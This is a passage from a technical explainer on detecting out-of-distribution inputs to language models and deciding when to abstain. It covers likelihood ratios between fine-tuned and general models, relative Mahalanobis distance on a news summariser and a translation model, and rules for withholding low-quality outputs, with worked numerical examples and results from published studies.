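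Nobody knows the true foreign distribution, so every practical version of the test uses a stand-in, which Zhang and Wischik call an OOD proxy. They show that several published repairs to Bishop's test are likelihood ratios with different proxies. One repair, for images, takes the image's log probability in bits and adds the number of bits a standard compression program needs to store the image. This uses the compression program as the general model, since storing an image in few bits in effect assigns it a high probability.

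### From a ratio to odds

Suppose the general model gives every token of two ten-token messages a probability of 0.2. The messages are equally fluent for that model, with a perplexity of 5 each. The specialised model gives the tokens of the first message 0.4 each and those of the second 0.1. The ratios are

first message: (0.4 / 0.2)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

second message: (0.1 / 0.2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

To turn a ratio into a probability of membership, one also needs to know how common such messages are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

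odds after reading the text = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

If one message in ten concerns a parcel, the odds of membership before reading are 1 to 9. After reading, the odds are 1,024 to 9 for the first message, or about 114 to 1, a probability of about 99%. For the second message, they are 1 to 9,216. If nine messages in ten concern parcels, the odds after reading are 9,216 to 1 for the first message and about 1 to 114 for the second.

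The starting odds matter more for short messages. "Can you help me?" probably has a ratio near 1, so reading it hardly changes the odds, and a sensible assistant would ask what the problem is. Changing the starting odds moves a detector's threshold but doesn't affect the order in which it ranks messages.

### Why the odds come out too strong

Odds of 114 to 1 would be correct if the specialised model exactly matched the distribution of genuine messages and the general model exactly matched that of off-topic messages to a parcel company. But the general model is closer to a model of the whole web. Off-topic messages to a parcel company are narrower and odder, and include many complaints about other firms and attempts to test the assistant. If a model of those messages gave each token of the first message a probability of 0.3, the ratio would be (0.4/0.3)¹⁰, or about 18, and the odds would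 be only about 2 to 1.

Errors multiply across tokens, so an error of a factor of 1.5 per token becomes a factor of 58 over ten tokens and more than 3,000 over twenty. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because a general model that assigns too little probability to the way people type in a chat window will do so for nearly every word.

The same thing happens with much simpler models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two models of a coin, in which the probability of heads is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Each head multiplies the ratio in favour of the second model by 4, and each tail divides it by 4. If the coin is fair, the two models are equally wrong, yet 55 heads and 45 tails give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of the second. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, an imbalance at least that large in either direction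 occurs more than a third of the time.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same problem in real data from macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability even when other measures of fit showed little difference between the models.

A deployer should therefore use the ratio as a score, not as actual odds. To estimate how likely a message with a score of 1,024 is to concern parcels, the parcel company could have employees read a few hundred messages with scores near that value and count how many do. A high AUROC cannot replace this check, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still produce odds that are wrong by a factor of a million.

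### Cancelling the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a ratio to recognise unfamiliar bacteria, three years before the same group's work on the news summariser. When a laboratory tests a blood sample for infection, it gets short fragments of DNA, and a classifier can assign each fragment to a known class of bacteria. The paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to bacteria nobody has identified yet. A classifier has no label for those and may put them in a known class with high confidence.

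One test imitated the way biologists discover bacteria. Ten classes discovered before 2011 were the familiar data, and 60 classes discovered after 2016 were the foreign data. Each input was a string of 250 DNA letters (A, C, G and T). A small language model was trained on the familiar strings to predict each letter from the ones before it. The likelihood it gave a string was a poor way to detect foreign ones, with an AUROC of 0.626.

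GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, caused much of the trouble. It varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. A foreign string could score well just because it had the right mix of letters, even if it had none of the patterns that distinguish the familiar bacteria.

Ren and colleagues treat an input as a mixture of two parts. The background part reflects general statistics such as GC-content, and the semantic part contains the patterns specific to the familiar data. In text, they suggest, the background would be common words such as "the" and "of", and the semantic part the words that carry the subject. The log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so one can split the log ratio in the same way:

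log LR = Σ over background tokens (log p_specialised − log p_background) + Σ over semantic tokens (log p_specialised − log p_background)

If both models predict the background equally well, the first sum is close to zero and only the semantic tokens affect the log ratio. Suppose a parcel enquiry has eight common words, each with a surprisal of 3 bits under both models, and two subject words, each with 4 bits under the specialised model and 12 under the background model. A cover-letter request has eight common words that are easier to predict, at 1 bit each under both models, and two subject words at 13 bits each under the specialised model and 12 under the background model. Under the specialised model alone, the totals are nearly the same, at 32 bits for the enquiry and 34 for the request. The log ratios are much further apart, at +16 bits for the enquiry and −2 bits for the request.

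Nobody has to label individual tokens. To build the background model, Ren and colleagues randomly replaced some of the letters in the training data, usually 10% to 20%, and trained a second model of the same design on the corrupted data. The corruption destroys the longer patterns but leaves the general statistics largely intact.

With this background model, the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.732, and to 0.755 when the team also penalised large parameter values in that model to prevent memorisation. The best of the other methods they tried, most of them based on classifiers, reached 0.697. Even at 0.755, an undiscovered bacterium looks more familiar than a known one in about a quarter of random pairs. The detector did better on bacteria that were genetically further from the ten familiar classes. The team needed some foreign examples to choose the corruption rate, and used bacteria discovered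 between 2011 and 2016.

On images the improvement was much larger. For the photographs and house numbers on which Bishop's test had done badly, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.93. For pictures of clothing against handwritten digits, it rose from 0.089 to 0.994. Black pixels explain most of the second case, because they are very easy to predict and the digits have more of them. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

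Corrupted data are less clearly suitable as a background for text. If a program randomly replaced 15% of the words in old parcel enquiries, "parcel" and "courier" would still be common, so the words that best reveal the subject would also partly cancel out in the comparison. A model of ordinary language avoids this problem, and anyone has been able to download one since about 2020.

### A pretrained model as the alternative

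Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pretrained model as the general model and its fine-tuned version as the specialised one. They argue that the foreign texts a system receives are nearly always human language, a tiny part of all possible strings of characters, and that a model pretrained on trillions of tokens describes human language fairly well. A company that has fine-tuned an open model already has both models needed to compute the ratio. Zhang and colleagues published the work at the AISTATS conference in 2025, where they reported that the method takes three lines of code to implement. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists it among the methods for detecting foreign text.

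The first test used posts from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) as the familiar text and short extracts from film reviews (SST-2) as the foreign text. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.008 with plain likelihood as the score and 1.000 with the ratio.

The first figure mostly reflects length, because the posts are much longer than the extracts. The same thing happened when Arora and colleagues compared long and short film reviews. A larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored only 0.009. Perplexity would have removed much of the effect of length, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it. The jump from 0.008 to 1.000 therefore overstates what the second model adds.

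Length may also have contributed to the ratio's score of 1.000. If fine-tuning saves a tenth of a bit per token on newsgroup posts, a 300-token post has a log ratio of 30 bits, while a 20-token sentence with the same saving has only 2. The ratio would then rank short texts as foreign whatever their subject. The comparison with IMDB film reviews is a better test because those reviews are paragraphs long. Plain likelihood scored 0.755 there and the ratio again scored 1.000, so the ratio must have reflected more than length.

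Newsgroup posts are very different from film reviews, and several older methods also scored above 0.95 on these pairs. Near-OOD detection is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three collections of requests to digital assistants, treating some kinds of request in each as foreign. In SNIPS, for example, they treated requests about the weather and restaurant bookings as foreign and the other five kinds as familiar. CLINC150 has 150 familiar kinds of request and a set of requests that fit none of them. The table gives the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for an older method that uses the label of each familiar request.

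| Collection | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Older method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio beat plain likelihood on all three collections. This gain is more convincing than the one on the newsgroup posts because the texts here are all short requests. On CLINC150, the ratio scored well below the method with labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 150 labels carry a lot of information about what the task contains. The breadth of the task could also be a factor. A model fine-tuned on 150 kinds of everyday request differs less from a general model than one fine-tuned on five, which gives the ratio a weaker signal. Using a model with 13 billion parameters made no difference on CLINC150, where the ratio scored 0.915.

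These results also give some evidence about which stand-in works best. An earlier ratio method used a background model trained on random combinations of words. When Zhang and colleagues reran it, it scored 0.883 on CLINC150 and 0.955 on SNIPS, compared with 0.917 and 0.993 for the pretrained model. The older method also used smaller models, which may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the view that the stand-in should resemble the texts people send.

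### Everyday questions for a mathematics model

The ratio worked less well with models that answer questions. One was MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 that Yu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions ("MetaMath", 2023). Zhang and colleagues took its familiar questions from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and its foreign ones from SQuAD (a reading test), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks).

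A question contains few words for a detector to score, so Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring the answer. The fine-tuned model writes an answer, and the detector compares how well the two models predict it, with or without the question as context. The published version repeats the test with a law model and a medicine model. The table gives the AUROC of each score for models with 7 billion parameters.

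| Familiar questions | Foreign questions | Question | Answer by itself | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | SQuAD | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| School mathematics | BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| School mathematics | PIQA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Competition mathematics | SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Competition mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
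| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Medicine | SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

For the mathematics model, the ratio computed on the question scored only 0.05 to 0.21 with SQuAD and BoolQ, which means it usually ranked inputs the wrong way round. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to short, uninformative questions. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not scores near zero.

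The April 2024 preprint by Zhang and colleagues contains a better clue. It lists scores for six questions. Each score is the log of the general model's probability for the question divided by the mathematics model's, so a higher score means the question is more foreign to the mathematics model. A school mathematics problem about a woman who sells duck eggs scored 73.6, and five everyday questions scored between 12 and 33. All six scores are positive, so the general model predicted even the mathematics problem better than the mathematics model did.

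MetaMath's training helps explain this result. Yu and colleagues trained it to predict the reasoning that follows a question, but never the question itself, which apparently made it worse at predicting questions of any kind. This effect adds up with each word, so longer questions tend to score higher. The duck problem has 52 words, while "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" has 8 and scored 12. Per word, the two scores are about 1.4 and 1.5, and the other four questions score between 1.7 and 2.7. Dividing by length would therefore have made the mathematics problem the least foreign of the six, by a small margin. Six examples are far too few to show that this would work in general, and length alone may not explain why PIQA caused no problem.

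Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC on SQuAD and BoolQ to between 0.69 and 0.75. The preprint's examples suggest why it didn't go higher. When asked about nuclear power plants, MetaMath wrote that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, took 60% of 50, and concluded that the country has 30 plants. This answer is nonsense, but it is written like a worked solution, which the specialised model predicts well, so it scored −76, even less foreign than the genuine mathematics answer at −54. When asked for a main topic of computational complexity theory, MetaMath gave a reasonable answer, "NP-Completeness", but it scored −1.5, the most foreign of the six. A detector with a threshold between −76 and −1.5 would have withheld the reasonable answer and accepted the nonsensical one.

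The repair also did not generalise to other subjects. For the law model, scoring the answer given the question produced an AUROC of 0.005 on PIQA, an almost completely reversed ranking, and scoring the answer by itself worked best. For the medicine model, the original score on the question worked best. The preprint recommended scoring the answer given the question. The published version recommends scoring the answer by itself, but that score was close to chance at separating school mathematics from SQuAD and BoolQ. A deployer would have to test all the scores on foreign questions before choosing one, although the ratio was attractive because it needed no foreign examples.

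### When the general model does not know the foreign text

Spam filtering shows what the ratio depends on. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages from four collections and treated spam as foreign. The last column of the table shows the result when they also fine-tuned the general model on spam.

| Collection | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, general model tuned on spam |
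|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

On text messages, plain likelihood clearly outperformed the likelihood ratio. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and both the general model and the model of legitimate messages give those spellings low probability. If both give a misspelt token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the token adds more than 13 bits of surprise to the plain score but leaves the ratio unchanged. The two scores performed about equally on SpamAssassin's emails, which include technical header data that is also unlike ordinary prose.

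Once the general model had learned from spam, the ratio's score on text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. So the ratio was sound, and the weak part was the stand-in for the foreign source. But ordinary classifiers that had also learned from spam did nearly as well. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, scored 0.988 on the same messages, and a support vector machine scored 0.997.

The ratio of two language models' probabilities is therefore a good test of membership if the general model predicts the foreign text well and the specialised model has learned to predict the kind of text being scored. The first condition failed for spam, and the second failed for MetaMath's questions. When both hold, as with the assistant requests in SNIPS, the ratio can work very well without any foreign examples.

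*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors of AI-written text, some of which wrongly flag human writers because they score a text by one model's probability alone. Adding a comparison with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a broad collection of human writing, with that model's weight set to its best value, raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 on one set of human texts and from 0.805 to 0.907 on another. However, it also made the detector worse at recognising text from other AI generators.

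For the parcel company, the ratio could separate customers' messages from unrelated requests, which a perplexity filter could not do. "parsel 4471 nt arived" is improbable under both models, but it should be less improbable under a specialised model trained on many such messages, giving it a ratio above 1. The fluent request for a cover letter should have a ratio below 1. A line of random characters is about equally improbable under both models, so its ratio could fall on either side of 1. The company would still need a perplexity check for that case, but would have to apply it only to messages that the ratio leaves in doubt, to avoid rejecting the customer with the missing parcel.

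## A news summariser given other kinds of text

Computing a likelihood ratio takes two complete language models. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with the internal vectors of one model, their BBC news summariser, using almost no extra computation. They then asked whether the model's summary of an unfamiliar kind of document is good enough to publish, since detecting such a document doesn't settle that question.

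The summariser was PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model from Google. Its encoder reads the whole document, and its decoder writes the summary one token at a time. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) used the largest version, which it lists at 500 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers fine-tuned it on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and tested it on five other collections. Two contained news, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other from 38 major publications. The other three contained Reddit stories, forum discussions and casual chats.

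A change of news publisher was sometimes enough to make the summariser fail. One article described a man who fled the police in Kansas City, stripped to his underwear and swam in a creek. The model summarised it as "All images are copyrighted". It gave the same summary of an article about a man in Dorset who found a crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters scored both summaries 1 out of 5.

That sentence is fluent, and the model may well have given it a high probability, because stock phrases are easy to predict. Copied text is easy to predict too. For an article about Rangers football club, the summariser copied one of the article's sentences word for word, and the raters gave the summary 4 out of 5. Examples like these may help explain why output perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles backwards, with an AUROC of 0.424.

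### Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues looked instead at where a document falls among the model's embeddings. The encoder produces a vector for every token, and averaging these vectors gives one embedding of 1,024 numbers for the whole document. From the embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles, the team computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new document with embedding z is

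MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly speaking, this is a squared distance. It measures how far the document is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the coordinates vary independently, one squares each coordinate's difference from the mean, divides by that coordinate's variance, and adds up the results.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and news articles centre on (0, 0) with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. An unusual news article at (6, 0.25) has a Mahalanobis distance of 36/4 + 0.0625/0.25, or 9.25. A chat at (0, 1.5) has a distance of 2.25/0.25, or 9. The chat is much closer to the centre in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is almost as large because news articles vary so little in the second coordinate.

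The unusual article still ranks as slightly more foreign than the chat. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects this by subtracting the document's distance from general text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

MD₀ is the same formula with the mean and covariance of a broad background collection. For the summariser, that collection was C4, a large set of web pages. In the example, suppose the background has mean (0, 2) and a variance of 4 in both coordinates.

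| Document | Position | Ruler distance | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news article | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Unusual news article | (6, 0.25) | 6.0 | 9.25 | 9.77 | −0.52 |
| Chat | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9.00 | 0.06 | 8.94 |

The unusual article is far from both news and web pages in general, so its two distances nearly cancel. The chat is ordinary for the web but odd for news, so its relative distance is almost as large as its distance from news. If both collections are normally distributed, the relative distance is, up to a constant, twice the log of the text's likelihood under the web background divided by its likelihood under news.

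The same calculation works on summaries, using an output embedding made by averaging the decoder's vectors over the summary's tokens. Ren and colleagues fitted the news distribution to human-written summaries of BBC articles, and the background distribution to the model's own summaries of C4 pages. The background therefore includes the kind of poor summary the model writes for unfamiliar documents, which should make such summaries easier to recognise.

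### Detecting the foreign documents

The table gives the AUROC of each score. The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression that Ren and colleagues trained to distinguish the input embeddings of BBC articles from those of C4 pages.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | 38 publications | Reddit stories | Forums | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
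| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Distance easily separated Reddit stories, forum discussions and chats from BBC news. CNN and Daily Mail articles were harder to separate, but subtracting the background raised the AUROC on inputs from 0.651 to 0.828. The AUROC on outputs was higher, at 0.944 and 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that repetitive or irrelevant summaries look very different from those people write, so the output reveals a problem that the input does not.

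Averaging perplexity over ten summaries of each document, with parts of the network randomly switched off each time, took ten times as long and still gave only 0.497 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same model and training collection, but left out the forum discussions because that dataset's creators had retracted it. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, output perplexity again ranked the texts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.417, and relative distance on outputs again did well, at 0.934. Plain distance on outputs scored 0.627, down from 0.944 in the original experiment, possibly because Hofmann and colleagues appear to have fitted the news distribution to summaries written by the model rather than by people. Their own method, which weights tokens before combining them instead of taking a plain average, reached 0.975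 on inputs without training on any foreign examples.

Input scores have a practical advantage because a system can compute them before it writes anything. In timings by Hofmann and colleagues, the encoder took about 28 milliseconds to read a batch of 32 documents and the distance calculation took half a millisecond, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds. A service likely to receive many foreign documents could avoid most of its computation by rejecting them at the input, and use the output score for the documents that pass.

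### Legal text and other translations

Ren and colleagues also trained a small English-to-French translation model on WMT15, a standard collection for translation research, and then tested it on text from other sources. They measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that agrees with human judges better than older automatic measures do. Hofmann and colleagues later trained a model of the same type on the same collection. The table gives the quality of the original model's translations and the AUROC of three scores.

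| English text | Translation quality | Input RMD | Output perplexity | Output perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| News from 2014 | 0.731 | 0.798 | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| Medicine | 0.643 | 0.840 | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Computing | 0.588 | 0.959 | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Film subtitles | 0.552 | 0.969 | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.957 | 0.657 | 0.718 |

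Every method did badly on legal text, with a best AUROC of 0.511 in the original study and 0.65 in the later one. The relative distance ranked legal text as more familiar than WMT15's own held-out sentences. Yet the model translated legal text better than anything else, including the held-out sentences, which scored 0.674.

This may be because the legal text, though it came from another source, closely resembled the training data. About 49% of its distinct words also occurred in a sample of that data, compared with 45% for the held-out sentences. The detectors failed on the legal text by the usual scoring, but a detector that flagged all of it would have discarded the model's best translations.

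On computing text, perplexity was badly backwards for Ren and colleagues, at 0.343, but worked well for Hofmann and colleagues, at 0.913. The first team trained its model for 2 million steps and the second for 100,000, which may account for some of the difference. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation better than summarising because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has acceptable summaries. Uncertainty about the next word in a translation is therefore more likely to mean that something is wrong. This fits their results, but it can't explain why perplexity failed on Ren and colleagues' translation model.

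### Predicting the quality of a summary

The news summariser also did much better on some kinds of unfamiliar text than on others. Ren and colleagues paid people to rate its summaries of 100 documents from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5, with three raters per summary. The average rating was 3.49 for BBC articles, 3.12 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.25 for Reddit stories and 1.88 for chats. A service that published only the BBC summaries could double its output by adding the CNN and Daily Mail ones, and its average rating would fall only to 3.31. Publishing all four kinds would lower it to 2.69.

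Ren and colleagues therefore used Kendall's rank correlation to test how well each score predicted the ratings. This is the share of summary pairs that the score ranks in the same order as the ratings, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that the score ranks about 63% of pairs correctly.

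The table includes a factual-consistency score, which is a separate model's estimate of whether the summary follows from the document. The last two rows combine perplexity with distance. The rank sum adds the percentiles of perplexity and output RMD, while the regression learns weights for perplexity and for the input and output distances.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chats | All four |
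|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Factual consistency | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity predicts summary quality modestly on BBC articles and barely at all on chats, where the correlation is 0.068. With only 100 summaries per collection, a correlation that small can easily arise by chance. Distance barely predicts quality on BBC articles, but it predicts quality better than perplexity does when all four collections are combined.

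Much of that advantage comes from the make-up of the test. When 400 summaries come in equal numbers from four collections, three-quarters of all pairs mix two collections. Summaries of chats and Reddit stories are usually worse than summaries of news, so a score can get most of those pairs right just by separating news from other text. A service that receives almost only BBC articles would gain little from distance and would do better with perplexity or the factual-consistency score.

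Output perplexity is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, which can happen even with a familiar article if it could be summarised in several ways. Distance is high when the document or summary is unlike those in the training data, even if the model gives one next word nearly all the probability. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from ambiguity in the task, and the second epistemic, because it comes from a lack of relevant training data.

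Suppose a summary that reads "All images are copyrighted" is at the 10th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance, for a sum of 105. A muddled summary of a BBC article is at the 90th and 20th percentiles, for a sum of 110, and a good summary is at the 25th and 30th, for a sum of 55. A system that withholds summaries with sums above 100 would withhold both bad ones, whereas ranking by perplexity alone would put the copyright notice first.

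Combining perplexity and output distance helped on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the rank sum had a correlation of 0.350 with the ratings, about twice that of either measure alone. However, output distance alone did better on the chats and Reddit stories, and perplexity alone did slightly better on BBC articles. The combination is therefore most useful for near-OOD documents and for mixed traffic where nobody knows the kind of document in advance.

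Ren and colleagues trained the regression on a random 10% of the data, measuring quality by the words each summary shared with one written by a person. The regression had therefore already learned from examples of the foreign documents. The rank sum, the other way of combining the scores, needs no quality labels and did almost as well.

### When to abstain

Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, found the best rule for abstaining when the penalties are known. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and c for abstaining, then the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, where p is the probability of being right. The system should therefore answer when p > 1 − c.

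Suppose a bad summary costs a news service £10 in complaints and corrections, and having an editor write the summary costs £2. Abstaining then costs a fifth as much as an error, so c is 0.2 and the service should publish only when the chance of a good summary is above 80%. Publishing has an expected cost of £1 when that chance is 90% and £3 when it is 70%, compared with £2 for the editor. If a bad summary cost £40, the threshold would rise to 95%.

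*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. With c at 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. But the system must still determine which side of the threshold p is on, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Neither perplexity nor Mahalanobis distance is a probability that the summary is good, so, as with the likelihood ratio, the news service would have to check a sample of outputs by hand to learn how often summaries with a given score are good.

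Chow's rule also assumes that p is correct for the input in question, and a model's own estimate of p may be badly wrong on foreign text. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds a separate term for this risk. In simplified notation, the system abstains when

(1 − a − b) × P(wrong) + b × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > a

Here P(wrong) is the estimated chance of an error if the input is familiar, a is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and b is the penalty for accepting a foreign one. The fraction is a likelihood ratio with the foreign source in the numerator. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and two inputs each have a 10% chance of error. If the fraction is 0.5 for the first input, the left side is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, and the system answers. If the fraction is 2 for the second, the left side is 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46, and the system abstains.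 Chow's rule would treat the two inputs alike because they have the same chance of error.

### Quality against abstention

When the costs are unknown, a developer can plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. The curve rises faster with a better score. Suppose five summaries have ratings of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3.2. With a good score, the developer withholds the summary rated 1 first, which raises the average to 3.75, and then the one rated 2, which raises it to 4.33. With a bad score, the developer might first withhold one of the summaries rated 4, which lowers the average to 3.

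On the summaries with human ratings, Ren and colleagues' combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for relative distance on outputs, 0.478 for the rank sum and 0.481 for the regression. These differences are small and come from only 400 documents. As the abstention rate rose, the rank sum removed chats and Reddit stories first, and it removed almost none of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it had withheld about 30% of all summaries.

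The classifiers were the worst guides to which summaries to withhold, with areas of 0.441 on outputs and 0.445 on inputs. Yet the classifier on inputs had been the best detector of foreign text and was nearly perfect at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles. Both classifiers gave those articles much the same scores as chats, so a developer could not use the scores to withhold the chats first. Relative distance put the articles between BBC news and chats, which matches the order of the human ratings.

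For translation, perplexity was a better guide than input distance until the system had withheld about 65% of its output, after which distance was better. The rank sum of the two had an area of 0.647, which was better than perplexity alone (0.627) and slightly better than COMET (0.644), a separate neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

### Tests on larger language models

Most current language models have only a decoder and learn from much broader data than BBC news. Hofmann and colleagues tested distance on Pythia-160M, a small model of this type trained on The Pile. They treated five collections as foreign, including company reports, clinical notes and Twitter posts. Input perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, and Mahalanobis distance 0.678. A single bell curve may describe such varied training data poorly. The team left large language models to future work, noting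 that these models' training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to say what counts as foreign.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe distance scores as good at spotting inputs unlike the training data. In their tests, however, these scores worked less well than simple baselines for deciding which outputs to withhold.

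In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found much the same with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two general models from 2024. On most datasets, using Ren and colleagues' distances to choose which answers to withhold was no better than choosing at random. This is closer to the original study's findings than it seems, because the newer tests used one dataset at a time, and the original distances also barely predicted quality within BBC articles.

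Vazhentsev and colleagues then changed the method to measure the distance of every token in an answer from tokens in answers known to be good, at every layer of the network. They trained a regression on good and bad answers to weight the layers. In a second version, the regression also received the probability of the whole answer.

The table shows results for Llama on some of the datasets. Each figure is the area under the curve of quality against abstention, rescaled so that 0 means withholding at random and 1 means withholding in the best possible order.

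| Dataset | Answer probability | Token distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC summaries) | −0.343 | 0.389 | 0.372 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.383 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Combining answer probability with distance worked better than either alone on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU, by a wide margin on MMLU. On the BBC articles, Llama's more probable summaries tended to be worse, so answer probability did worse than random and adding it to distance did not help. The combined methods had the best average ranks across all the datasets. They added 5% to 8% to the model's running time, while methods that generate several answers and compare them added at least 315%.

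These gains depended on having labelled examples from the same dataset. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on other datasets, its result on the chat summaries fell from 0.383 to 0.207, less than half of what answer probability achieved with no training. A version that combined the rankings from distance and probability was more robust, at 0.413, and had the best average rank in this harder test. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs would probably do better to combine ranks than to train a regression. The team tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters, and none of these studies repeats the original mix of familiar and foreign documents on a model current in 2026.

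Other researchers have replaced perplexity and distance with a model that judges the answer directly. Ye and Ng (2024) trained such a judge without human ratings in *Self-Judge*. The model being judged scored its own answers by comparing them with reference answers, and the judge learned to predict those scores from the question and answer alone. The system withholds any answer whose predicted score is below a threshold. Like the factual-consistency score, a judge estimates quality without first checking whether the input is foreign.

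Withholding a long answer entirely often discards useful information. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give the example of a biography that includes Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth, where a model may be unsure of the day but confident about the year. Their method splits the answer into single claims and replaces each doubtful one with a vaguer claim that the model is more confident about, so the biography might say only that Earhart was born in 1897.

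## Distance from known examples inside a pretrained model

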